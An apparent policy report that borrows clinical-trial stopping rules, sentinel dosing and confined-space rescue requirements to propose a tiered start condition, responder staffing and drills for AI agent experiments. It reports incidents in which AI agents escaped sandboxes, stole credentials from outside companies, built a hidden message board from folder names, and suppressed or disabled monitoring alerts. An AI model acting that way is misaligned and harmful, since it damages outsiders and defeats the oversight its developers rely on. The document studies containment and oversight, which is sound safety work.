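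The committee works under a written charter. The FDA wants all members to agree to it before they first analyse the data, and ideally before the first participant enrols. The charter covers the questions the committee will answer, the recommendations it may make, its meeting schedule and the conditions for calling an extra meeting. It also specifies who prepares the unblinded figures, who may see them, and what results would justify ending the trial early. If these rules were set later, people who had seen the results could easily choose ones that gave the answer they wanted.

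Sponsors may attend the open part of a meeting, which covers matters such as recruitment and late data. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the figures attend the closed part. Committee members may accept a fee, but they should have no other ongoing financial link with the sponsor or its direct competitors. FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. It recognises that defining independence too strictly would exclude many of the people who know the field best.

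The committee makes recommendations, but the sponsor decides whether to follow them. This leaves the decision with the organisation responsible for the participants, but also with the one that has the most money at stake. A sponsor would still find it awkward to ignore the committee, because the recommendation should be in writing, the sponsor must investigate whether the safety findings behind it are reportable, and FDA can ask for the committee's records once the trial is over. An AI company's outside advisers would have less influence, because no regulator routinely reads their advice.

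Monitoring committees work best in long trials. FDA warns that a committee may be of little use if a trial enrols participants quickly and follows them only briefly. For these trials, it suggests pausing before each dose increase or appointing an independent monitor who can act faster. An agentic trial that lasts a day is much more like these short trials than the years-long Women's Health Initiative.

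Regulators learn of problems later than the people at the trial site do. Under American rules, an investigator must immediately report a serious adverse event, such as one that puts a participant in hospital, to the sponsor. If the event was unexpected and the drug may have caused it, the sponsor has 15 days to tell FDA from the day it decides that the event qualifies. For a death or a life-threatening reaction, the limit is seven days from when the sponsor first hears of it. A sponsor that concludes that a drug poses an unreasonable risk must end the trials within five working days. FDA issued two guidance documents on safety reporting in December 2025, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*. These reports can protect patients at other hospitals, but the investigator has to act sooner to protect the next patient on the same ward.

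### Stopping because a drug works

The more often a committee looks at the data, the more likely it is to be misled by chance. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing. If a committee looks four times and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, it has about a 13 percent chance of declaring a useless drug effective.

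Statisticians deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at the early looks. Under the Haybittle–Peto rule, the committee stops early only if the p-value is below 0.001, and the final analysis uses roughly the usual 0.05. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts out much stricter and relaxes as data accumulate. It uses the statistic z, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance). With four evenly spaced looks, the committee stops if

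**z > 2.02 ÷ √t**

where t is the share of the planned data collected so far, and z counts as positive whichever group is doing better. After a quarter of the data, √t is 0.5, so z must exceed about 4.05. The table converts these limits into p-values.

| Share of data collected | Haybittle–Peto: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
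| 75% | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| 100% (final analysis) | about 0.05 | 0.043 |

The strictness of the Haybittle–Peto rule makes sense when stopping a trial for benefit, because a mistake could lead doctors to prescribe a useless drug for years, but it would make no sense in a sudden catastrophe. In the London trial, all six men who received the drug became critically ill, and the two on placebo stayed well. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) gives a p-value of 0.036 for this result, using a standard test. That is far too high to justify stopping a trial under the rule.

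### Stopping because a drug harms

FDA notes that committees usually demand less proof of harm than of benefit before they stop a trial. A small trial can simply count events. Suppose the rule is to stop if two of the first ten patients have a serious event. If each patient has the same chance r of such an event, and one patient's event doesn't affect another's, the probability that the rule stops the trial is

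**1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ − 10r(1 − r)⁹**

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no events and of exactly one. If the true event rate is 5 percent, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.599 − 0.315, or about 0.09. If the true rate is 30 percent, it is 1 − 0.028 − 0.121, or about 0.85. If 5 percent is acceptable for this drug and 30 percent is not, the rule would wrongly stop an acceptable drug about one time in eleven and fail to stop a dangerous one about one time in seven.

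A stricter rule would stop at the first event. The table compares the two.

| True rate of serious events | Chance of stopping at one event | Chance of stopping at two events |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Stopping a trial after one event catches nearly every dangerous drug but also halts 40 percent of the acceptable ones. That could be too many when the participants are cancer patients with no other treatment. The stricter rule is easier to defend for healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit from the drug.

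### TGN1412 in London

TGN1412 was an antibody that directly stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell, and its makers hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and a form of blood cancer. The first human dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, was 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. On the morning of March 13, 2006, staff at a private research unit on the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital began giving the drug to healthy young men.

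In the TGN1412 drug trial, staff infused the eight volunteers 10 minutes apart, according to *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), a report by the hospital doctors who later treated the men. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion. By then, all or nearly all of the six men due to get the drug had received it. Attarwala (2010) states in *TGN1412*, a review of the case, that the first man was already ill when staff infused the last.

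The drug had set off a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory signals. The men's blood pressure fell about four hours after the infusion. Staff gave the first dose of steroids, which suppress the immune system, after about five and a half hours. One man went into intensive care after 12 hours and the other five after about 16. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

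The trial had a safety board, and the protocol required investigators to observe each group for 14 days and get the board's approval before giving the next group a higher dose. But there was no comparable wait between volunteers within a group, so the board had no chance to prevent the harm. The Royal Statistical Society argued that investigators should leave a "proper interval" between one volunteer and the next, long enough for problems to appear. If staff had waited two hours between infusions and treated a severe headache with shivering and back pain as a reason to stop, probably only one man would have received the drug. If they had waited for a fall in blood pressure, they would have needed almost five hours, which is still far shorter than the 14 days already planned between groups.

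The response was slow even though the reaction was foreseeable. An immunologist consulted for the application had mentioned cytokine release and called the risk low. Neither the ethics committee nor the regulator's medical assessor asked what the unit would do if the reaction occurred, or why the doses were so close together. Under the protocol, blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the results arrived too late to guide treatment. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it launches the next runs after one hour when its monitor takes six hours to read a transcript.

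### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

Ten years later, the French company Biotrial tested a drug called BIA 10-2474 for the Portuguese firm Bial. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious trouble, according to *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016). Biotrial then gave new groups daily doses for several days.

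One group took 20 milligrams a day and the next took 50. Two French government inspectors questioned that increase because the companies did not yet have the blood-level results from the 20-milligram group (d'Autume and Duhamel, *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation*, 2016). An expert committee's findings, published by the French drug regulator, make the larger dose look even harder to justify. Animal studies had suggested that 10 to 40 milligrams would block the enzyme completely, but 5 milligrams nearly did so in the volunteers (ANSM, *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee*, 2016).

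On January 10, 2016, a volunteer in the 50-milligram group fell ill after his fifth dose and went into hospital. Biotrial recognised that the drug might be the cause. The next morning, staff gave the other volunteers their sixth dose at the usual time. By then the man had been in hospital for more than 10 hours and his condition had worsened before dawn, but nobody at Biotrial had asked how he was. Nobody told the other volunteers about his condition or asked whether they still consented, as French law required.

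Biotrial stopped the trial that afternoon, and the regulator heard about it on January 14, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Essai clinique trois manquements majeurs*. The first man died, and five other volunteers went into hospital. No one can know how much harm the sixth dose did, but a phone call would probably have prevented that dose. The mistake resembles the one at OpenAI on June 27, when responders let a suspicious evaluation continue.

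A written rule might have settled whether to give the others their next dose after the first man went into hospital. The protocol had a threshold for halting dose increases, but it applied only if at least half the group had severe events, meaning events that kept them from their daily activities. It had no threshold for serious events, such as a hospital stay, and no rule for stopping treatment within a group.

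The regulator should have been told without delay, and the inspectors treated the wait until January 14 as a major failing. The same report would have been on time in the United States, where companies have seven days to report a life-threatening reaction.

### Sentinel dosing, resuscitation and accreditation

After the London trial, the British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group's final report made 22 recommendations (Day 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). One was that trials of this type should give the first dose to a single person and then wait long enough for any reaction to develop (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*), a practice called sentinel dosing. Investigators often give a second person a placebo at the same time to preserve the blinding.

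*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes the European Medicines Agency's own guideline, published in 2007 and revised after Rennes. The 2007 version called for immediate access to resuscitation staff and equipment, and for intensive care to be readily available. This is very close to a standing response capacity. The revised version gives much more detail on when to stop. One serious reaction that may be due to the drug should normally be enough to stop, and so should severe reactions in two members of the same group. Under such a rule, Biotrial would have had to stop before the sixth dose.

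Britain's regulator also introduced voluntary accreditation in 2008 for units that run early trials, with inspections of their facilities, staff and emergency arrangements. France already licensed its research sites. After the Rennes trial, the health ministry had regional agencies inspect every authorised centre that ran early trials, according to Groupe Hospitalier Pitie-Salpetriere's *The Inspection Campaign of French Phase I/II Research Sites*.

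Accreditation on its own may not achieve much. Biotrial had a valid licence and had passed two inspections in 2014. d'Autume and Duhamel also concluded that the trial's design broke no rule, even though it had no sentinel at the 50-milligram dose. For nine years, European guidance had recommended a level of caution that depended on the expected risk, and Bial had judged that this drug needed no special precautions. A start condition for AI that applied only to experiments the developer itself called high-risk would have the same weakness.

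Regulators did much better at warning others. FDA put trials of similar drugs on hold, one of them until December 2016, as *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* records. After nearly 18 months of investigation, American and European regulators decided that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*. The other trials had therefore stopped for a danger they didn't share, but nobody could have known that in January. FDA could act across companies because it already knew which companies were testing which drugs. No authority is known to keep a comparable list of AI experiments.

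### One run, then a wait, then more

AI developers could easily copy sentinel dosing by starting one run, watching it to the end and reading the log before launching others. The wait has to be long enough for trouble to appear. In the 1990s a pilot study of the hepatitis drug fialuridine treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first seemed to show no liver damage. In the next trial a patient's liver failed in the 13th week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but Attarwala reports that seven more patients developed severe liver damage and five of them died. Some of Anthropic's hacking runs involved up to 34 hours of work, so watching for an hour would have shown little.

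One clean sentinel run is also weak evidence, because sentinel runs are good at catching common behaviour but nearly useless for rare behaviour. In London the drug harmed everyone who took it, so a single volunteer would have revealed the danger. Agents misbehaved in only about 8 percent of AISI's runs, so AISI would have needed about 35 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At the rate Anthropic found in its July review, one run in about 23,500, the same chance would have required roughly 70,000 runs.

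Growing in stages helps, but clean early stages don't rule out later trouble. After n clean runs, the true rate of trouble could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After a hundred clean runs, the rate could still be 3 percent, which would mean about 30 bad runs in the next thousand, so the live monitor has to stay on at every stage.

The stopping rule should be written down before the first run. An AI experiment should normally stop the first time an agent reaches a system outside the test. At AISI's rate, the probability of stopping within the first ten runs would have been about 0.57 under a one-event rule and about 0.20 under a two-event rule. A false stop leaves some of an AI developer's computers idle, whereas in medicine it may delay a treatment that patients need. In Rennes and at OpenAI, a one-event rule would have taken the decision away from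 people who were inclined to continue.

Clinical trials also separate two jobs that AI companies tend to combine. The investigator stops treatment in an emergency, and the monitoring committee judges whether the accumulated results justify continuing. In an AI experiment, an on-duty responder could do the first job and a small panel outside the research team could do the second. The panel would decide when to move from ten runs to a thousand, or when to restart after a stop. Its members would need access to the logs and a written charter from the beginning.

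### Where the comparison fails

Trial volunteers consent after learning the known risks, and they may leave at any time. The companies that AI agents broke into in 2026 had not consented and did not know the tests existed. Consent, and sometimes a possible benefit to the patient, can justify some danger in a trial, but neither applies to a stranger whose server an agent attacks. This is an argument for stopping AI experiments on weaker evidence than doctors require to stop a trial. Harm is also harder to detect in AI experiments, because a sick volunteer is usually in front of the investigator, whereas a hacked company may be on another continent.

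Stopping rules are calculated from counts of separate events. One patient's reaction doesn't normally cause another's, but OpenAI's agents shared tools and stolen passwords, so their misbehaviour spread. Around 1,200 agents on one message board were closer to a single large experiment than to 1,200 patients. A single bad run can also harm thousands of people, so counting runs is a poor measure of damage.

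Nor does a drug respond to being watched. A model that notices close supervision in the first run may behave differently in the thousandth.

A committee can do little about harm that develops faster than it can meet. Harm took years to become clear in the Women's Health Initiative, but only about an hour in the London trial. No panel could have met in the half-hour that OpenAI's agents needed to steal working credentials, so automatic stops and on-duty responders have to handle such emergencies.

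## A start condition for AI experiments, worked through

Biosafety rules require an emergency plan, but they don't require anyone to check on the morning of an experiment that the people named in the plan are at work. US rules on confined spaces do require such a check, and US nuclear rules make emergency staffing a condition of a reactor's first licence.

### Rescue as a condition of entry

A confined space is a tank, sewer or similar place that a worker can enter but may struggle to leave. If the air or another hazard inside could kill, workers need a permit to enter, and the employer must arrange for rescue. According to *Appendix F to § 1910.146*, guidance from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, an employer that merely posts a rescue service's number or plans to dial 911 does not comply. The employer must contact the service beforehand and find out whether its rescuers can do the job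 and arrive in time.

How close the rescuers must be depends on how fast the hazard acts. If the air is immediately dangerous, or could quickly become so if a fan fails, the team has to stand by at the entrance. If the worst danger is a broken bone, a team that can arrive in 10 or 15 minutes might be good enough. OSHA expects that employers who follow the rest of the standard will almost never need a rescue, but it still requires them to have a team ready.

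Emergency responders have to remain available for as long as the work continues. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1926.1211 Rescue and emergency services* (2015) requires a supervisor on a construction site to verify that rescuers are available and that the means of calling them work. The employer must also be told immediately if the rescuers become unavailable, so that it can call the workers out. An AI laboratory could copy this by having its software halt the agents whenever a responder logs off and nobody takes over.

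Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.47 Emergency plans*, a nuclear power reactor cannot get its first operating licence until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds "reasonable assurance" that people can and will protect the public in an emergency. The operator must define each shift's emergency duties, keep enough staff on site at all times to begin a response, hold regular drills and correct the problems they reveal. The NRC makes this finding only once, and a licence renewal doesn't need a new one.

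The rule is flexible in ways that would be useful for AI. An operator may load fuel and test the reactor at up to 5 percent of its power before anyone has reviewed the state and local emergency plans, if preparations at the site are adequate. An applicant that doesn't meet the requirements can also argue that the gap doesn't matter at its plant, or that temporary measures make up for it.

When the NRC introduced the rule in 1980, it gave reactors already in operation four months to correct serious deficiencies before deciding whether to shut them down. In July, NRC (2026) proposed changing the rule to let every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, in which regulators judge operators more by what they can do than by what their plans contain. This approach suits AI experiments because a rule can set a maximum time for stopping an experiment and let each laboratory decide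 how to meet it.

### What the loss-of-control proposals add

Research on losing control of AI supplies other parts of a start condition. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare containment that is fast and flexible. Participants in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* also wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance. A start condition based on this advice would have to specify how fast containment must be and how often developers must practise the protocols.

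A responder also needs a severity scale, but most existing scales serve other purposes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels for policymakers and researchers. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research environments or controlled evaluations. This classification helps a government follow a trend, but a responder needs to know what the agent has reached. An agent in an evaluation may already be inside another company's network.

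Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. In Class 0, responders can contain the problem within a single data centre. Class 1 responses significantly restrict infrastructure such as networks, and Class 2 responses are emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure such as power. A start condition for experiments is meant to keep every incident in Class 0. He also suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until responders confirm that the threat is gone.

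His division between accidents and deliberate resistance is hard to apply in the first minutes, when nobody knows which is happening. He recommends automatic stops mainly for accidents, but for a single experiment they make sense in both cases, because a false alarm does far less harm than it would in the infrastructure shutdowns that worry him most. His framework also leaves out detection and verification, so a start condition has to get those from somewhere else.

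Hazard analysis can show how a stop might go wrong. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a method from aviation and other dangerous industries to an AI agent that might steal its developer's code. In STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts list every command that keeps a system safe and check each for four kinds of error. Staff might fail to order a shutdown, order one when nothing is wrong, order it too late, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.

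The analyst then works out why each of these could happen. In one of Mylius's scenarios, staff detect an attempted theft but let the agent finish an important task under closer monitoring, because the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research leaders. He published this almost ten months before OpenAI's staff let a suspicious evaluation continue on June 27, though OpenAI has not said why they did. In another scenario, a command to wipe the agent's memory fails and nobody notices, because nothing checks whether it worked.

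Such an analysis can take little staff time. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it provides little evidence about how well the method finds dangers from AI agents.

### Three tiers of experiment

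The scheme below draws on these proposals, the two precedents and the incidents of 2026. It is not an existing standard, and no company or regulator is known to use it. It covers training runs and tests in which a model can act through tools, but not tests that ask only for written answers.

Four questions determine the tier:

- Is the model at least as capable as one that has already broken out of a sandbox?
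- Has the tester removed filters, refusals or instructions that would restrain it?
- Can it reach anything outside its own sandbox, including a shared server?
- Will more than 100 runs be active at once?

The capability question compares the model with an existing one because that is quicker than measuring every ability. OpenAI similarly requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Runs that overlap in time and share an environment count together, so a tester can't reach a lower tier by giving each batch a different name.

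| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | No more than one "yes" | Two "yes" answers, or any access to the live internet | Three or four "yes" answers |
| Responders | One on call; runs stop automatically if a page goes unanswered | One on shift while agents run, and one on call | Two on shift while agents run, one of them from outside the research team |
| Maximum time to stop | 4 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes for all runs; 1 minute, automatically, for the flagged run |
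| Outside contacts | Model developer, sandbox operator, national cybersecurity agency | Also the security teams of services that agents may seek out | Also a forensic firm and an independent investigator, both under contract |
| Readiness drill | Every 12 months | Every 3 months | Before each new model or environment, and monthly while tests continue |

The times are judgements based on a few incidents. AISI stopped its runs within an hour in July, so a competent team has already done what Tier 2 requires. For Tier 3, the relevant figure is the 29 minutes OpenAI's agents took to steal working credentials from Hugging Face. Under the time budget described earlier, a 15-minute stop would leave 14 minutes for detection. OpenAI's Control Room can halt output in 35 seconds, so an automatic stop within a minute is feasible. The yearly drill for Tier 1 matches the confined-space and select agent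 rules.

OpenAI's July evaluation gets four "yes" answers, and AISI's test gets at least three. Anthropic's hacking evaluations are harder to score, because the staff believed that Claude had no internet access and would have answered "no" to that question. An answer should therefore count as "no" only if someone has just tested it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a small model browsing ordinary websites. That experiment might have scored only one "yes", so the scheme puts all live internet access in Tier 2 or above. Because the scheme has been adjusted to fit past incidents, it may fit the next one less well.

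Testers will sometimes need exceptions, and the nuclear rule's approach would work here too. Someone outside the research team could let an experiment start without a required item if a written temporary measure made up for it, such as running ten agents instead of the planned thousand.

### A hacking test with 1,000 agents

Suppose a laboratory wants to measure how well an unreleased model can hack. The laboratory will run 1,000 agents at once, each on its own task, with the filters off. The agents can download software from an internal package server. The model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so all four answers are "yes" and the test is in Tier 3.

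Before launch, a supervisor from outside the research team checks the evidence for each of these items:

- **Isolation.** A test program inside the sandbox has tried to reach the internet, other sandboxes and the package server's storage, and failed. The model has then tried to escape under close supervision.
- **Tasks.** Every task has a stored solution that works, and every target is online.
- **Scope.** The agents' instructions state the targets and limits as orders, and the monitor has the same list.
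- **Monitor.** A planted violation has set off a page on the responders' phones that day.
- **Roster.** Two named people have confirmed that they will be on duty for each hour, until staff have dealt with the last alert.
- **Authority.** A signed statement allows either responder to halt everything without asking.
- **Stop command.** It reports how many agents are still running, using a count from the host machines.
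- **Contacts.** Someone has reached a person at each emergency number within the past month.
- **Drill.** The current responders have passed one in this environment.

The items on isolation, tasks, scope and monitoring largely follow the practices that Anthropic asks of its outside testers. The others cover the human response. Where there are several barriers, the laboratory should check the isolation by testing each one with the others switched off, using a harmless program. OpenAI, for example, now puts separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider cluster. If a test program is blocked while both are on, that shows only that at least one of them works.

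The laboratory's launch software won't start the agents until the supervisor has confirmed every item. It rechecks the roster at each shift change, for the same reason that the confined-space rules require notice when rescuers become unavailable.

### The first drill fails

A drill should resemble a real emergency. OSHA tells rescue teams to practise in spaces representative of the real ones or harder. For the laboratory, that means running 1,000 agents on harmless puzzles in the actual test environment, at an hour when people are tired.

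The staged incident copies part of the July attack. On July 9, according to OpenAI, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. Later that night another agent did the same, tried to reach the internet, and was refused. It then got out through the package server. The refused connection would have been a good point to stop, because it came more than a day before Hugging Face's server first leaked its settings. In the drill, a scripted program takes control of its virtual machine at 3:00 on a Sunday morning and tries to contact an outside address that the laboratory owns. The responders know that a drill will happen that week but not when.

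The monitor pages the two responders at 3:06. One has stepped away and the other is reading an older alert, so nobody acknowledges the page until 3:13. The responder who acknowledges it can't tell whether the program's behaviour is part of the exercise and phones the researcher in charge, who wakes up, looks at the log and says it isn't. At 3:31 the responder decides to stop the evaluation. A minute later, 940 agents have halted and the screen shows the stop as successful.

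The other 60 are still running. A scheduler had restarted them after a fault and given them a new label, which the stop command did not cover. The second responder notices their network traffic and halts the last one at 4:07. Stopping everything has taken 61 minutes, and the limit is 15.

Most of the delay came from two specific faults, so a vague verdict such as "respond faster" would not help. The responders had the authority to stop but still felt they needed permission, which added 18 minutes. The stop command did not check whether it had worked, which added another 35. STPA might have revealed both faults in advance, since they are close to the scenarios Mylius describes.

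The laboratory adds a rule that responders halt first and phone afterwards whenever an agent tries to leave the sandbox. It changes the stop command so that it acts on the host machines regardless of an agent's label and also blocks the scheduler. It also sends every page to both responders and requires one of them to stay at the screen. A week later it holds another drill on a different shift.

| Stage | First drill | Second drill |
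|---|---|---|
| From page to acknowledgement | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Deciding to stop | 18 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Halting the agents the command covered | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Finding and halting the rest, or confirming that none remain | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| **Time to stop** | **61 minutes** | **9 minutes** |

The laboratory has now passed, but a single pass is weak evidence. Responders who would miss the limit half the time have a 50 percent chance of passing one drill and a 12.5 percent chance of passing three in a row. Short surprise alerts on each shift would therefore be more informative than one elaborate exercise. The drill mainly tests what people do after an alert, because a scripted program is easier to catch than an agent that improvises.

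The NRC's four-month grace period made sense for reactors that were already supplying electricity. Nobody depends on this evaluation, which hasn't started, so the laboratory can wait to begin it until its responders pass.

### One agent, then a thousand

The laboratory starts with a single agent, as a cautious clinical trial starts with a single volunteer, and everyone on the checklist is already on duty. The nuclear rule's allowance for low-power testing is an imperfect precedent for preparing less when there is only one agent, because a single agent with a stolen password could do serious damage, while a reactor at 5 percent power produces a small fraction of its normal heat. The list of outside contacts can be shorter only if the agent has no route out of its sandbox.

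The run lasts 34 hours, as long as some of Anthropic's runs, and the log contains nothing unusual. The laboratory moves on to ten agents. In the sixth hour, one of them finds that it can create an empty folder on the package server and names the folder after a file it needs. The monitor ends that agent's run at once, and the responders stop the other nine within five minutes.

No outsider has been harmed. The folder is still a concern because in July OpenAI's agents built their message board out of folder names, though on an ordinary research network it might have looked harmless. The isolation check had tested whether a program could write files to the server, but not whether it could create folders. The laboratory makes the server fully read-only, adds folders to the check, deletes what the agent left behind and goes back to one agent.

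After clean runs with one, ten and 100 agents, it launches all 1,000. Some problems may still appear only at full scale, so both responders stay on shift to the end.

### What the responders cost

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes

**168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people**

before any leave. If each person is away for seven weeks a year on holiday, in training or ill, the figure rises to 4.2 × 52 ÷ 45, or about 4.9. One permanent seat therefore means hiring five people, and the two seats in Tier 3 mean ten. At an assumed cost of $300,000 each, ten people would cost $3 million a year.

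A leading developer can afford that many people. This spring Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers, fifteen times as many, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Large companies could also train some of their existing night security staff as responders. Automatic monitoring is another expense. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models, although this varies a good deal between workloads.

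For a small tester, ten salaries could be the end of its hacking evaluations. But responders on shift are needed only while agents are running, and most small testers don't run dangerous experiments all year. If the 1,000-agent test goes smoothly, its four stages take up to 34 hours each. Allowing 36 hours a stage for two responders, the total is

**4 × 36 × 2 = 288 hours of work**

or a little over seven working weeks for one person. At the same assumed salary and 1,800 working hours a year, that comes to $48,000. Four people on 12-hour shifts could cover each stage, with a few days' rest before the next. Someone must still be reachable afterwards, in case an agent left something behind.

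A tester could also try to qualify for a lower tier. If the laboratory installed all the software in advance, removed the package server, and ran its agents in groups of 100, only two answers would still be "yes". The experiment would then fall in Tier 2, which needs one responder on shift instead of two. But the work would take twelve blocks of 36 hours: one for a single agent, one for ten agents, and ten for the groups of 100. Running time would rise from six days to 18, and staffing from 288 responder-hours to 432. The slower plan is safer, because fewer agents are active at once and they share no server, but it saves no money on staff.

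Running only during office hours is cheaper still, since the researchers' colleagues can watch the run. A 34-hour run then takes five working days, and the tester must suspend the entire virtual machine each evening, not just the model. This breaks some tasks, such as those that depend on a live connection to a target.

Small testers could also share responders. According to the confined-space guidance, an off-site rescue team may be cheaper than an on-site one and nearly as effective. If five testers shared one permanent seat, each would pay for about one person. Suppose each tester pages the responder once a week and every page takes two hours to resolve. The responder would be busy for 10 of the week's 168 hours, and about 6 percent of pages would arrive while another was still open. The real share would be higher, because several testers often receive the same new model at about the same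 time, and their agents may misbehave in the same week. When two pages overlapped, an automatic halt would have to deal with the second until the responder was free.

The developer that supplies the model is a natural candidate for this role. Anthropic, for example, can already cut off a tester's agents, but it would need to receive the tester's alerts and take part in the tester's drills. If the tester runs the model on its own machines, an outside responder would need a remote stop command. That command should only be able to halt the agents, so that someone who stole it could interrupt the research but not read or change it.

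## Arguments over making the condition binding

A developer could adopt a start condition voluntarily, and at the costs worked out above a large one would barely notice the expense. Compelling every developer to do so needs a stronger case, because a badly written rule would hold up useful research. No single author makes the argument below, which draws on the incidents of 2026 and several published proposals:

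1. High-risk AI experiments can harm people outside the laboratory.
2. Prevention sometimes fails.
3. A response prepared in advance reduces the harm.
4. Nobody can improvise such a response in time.
5. Left to themselves, developers prepare too little, because other people bear part of the harm.

If all five premises are true, someone other than the developer should be able to require a standing response capacity before the experiment starts.

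### How well the premises hold up

The July attack showed that these experiments can harm outsiders. OpenAI's agents got into five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that they also compromised credentials on four other platforms. But nobody was injured, and the damage was modest. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure at risk, but that has not happened.

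There is evidence that prevention has failed at several companies. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from sandboxes. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, after publicly disclosing 27 cases. The premise requires only that prevention sometimes fails, and these incidents support it even though many may never have affected an outsider. Neither count gives a failure rate, because neither includes the experiments that went well.

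There is less evidence that a prepared response reduces harm. AISI's halt within an hour is the best example, but nobody knows how much further its agents would have gone without it. The timing of the Hugging Face attack is more persuasive, because a halt at any point in the 13 hours before the agents gained administrator-level access would probably have protected some systems.

How well a team can improvise an emergency response depends on the task. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations the day it found trouble, although its safety policy didn't require it to. AISI also improvised, since it had no monitor built for its test. Both had experienced staff already at work, so they were improvising less than it might seem. Improvisation worked badly for noticing the trouble and for shutting down everything connected with it. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last known copy of its misbehaving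 models.

The claim that developers prepare too little is a standard argument about harm that falls on other people. Suppose responders cost $3 million a year and prevent $8 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 30 percent. Hiring them would save the developer only $2.4 million, so it hires nobody, even though hiring them would make society $5 million better off. The developer would hire them voluntarily only if it bore more than 37.5 percent (3 ÷ 8) of the harm.

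Nobody has measured the real share, but it isn't zero. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Reputation matters too. Amodei describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies usually then take more interest in those practices. However, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

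OpenAI and Anthropic both improved their monitoring a great deal after their incidents became public, which suggests that embarrassment leads companies to improve. But it does so only after the harm, and mostly at the companies that were embarrassed. The case for a binding requirement is therefore strongest for developers that have not yet had a public incident.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that agents act faster than people, as the theft of Hugging Face's credentials showed. This is a sound objection to a rule that requires only someone reachable by phone, but not to one that, like Tier 3 above, also requires an automatic stop and leaves people the slower work, such as warning victims.

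Preparedness could also create false confidence. None of the writers cited here makes this objection, but a manager might approve a riskier test because a team is on call, and that team may be less effective than it appears. Boone (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents in use inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Responders who took a lack of alerts to mean that nothing was wrong would have been worse off than responders who knew they had no monitor.

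Surprise drills and a planted violation on the day of the test would expose many such failures, and a drill that takes 61 minutes against a limit of 15 would correct a developer's overconfidence. The rule can also reduce the temptation by never letting a developer substitute extra responders for isolation. In the three-tier scheme, an open network connection raises the number of responders required, but hiring more responders doesn't make an open connection acceptable.

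Some critics would rather spend the money on containment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use any slowdown to introduce "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing". He was discussing the pace of development and not responders, but his priority is clear. The two kinds of spending are related by

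**expected harm = chance of an escape × harm after an escape**

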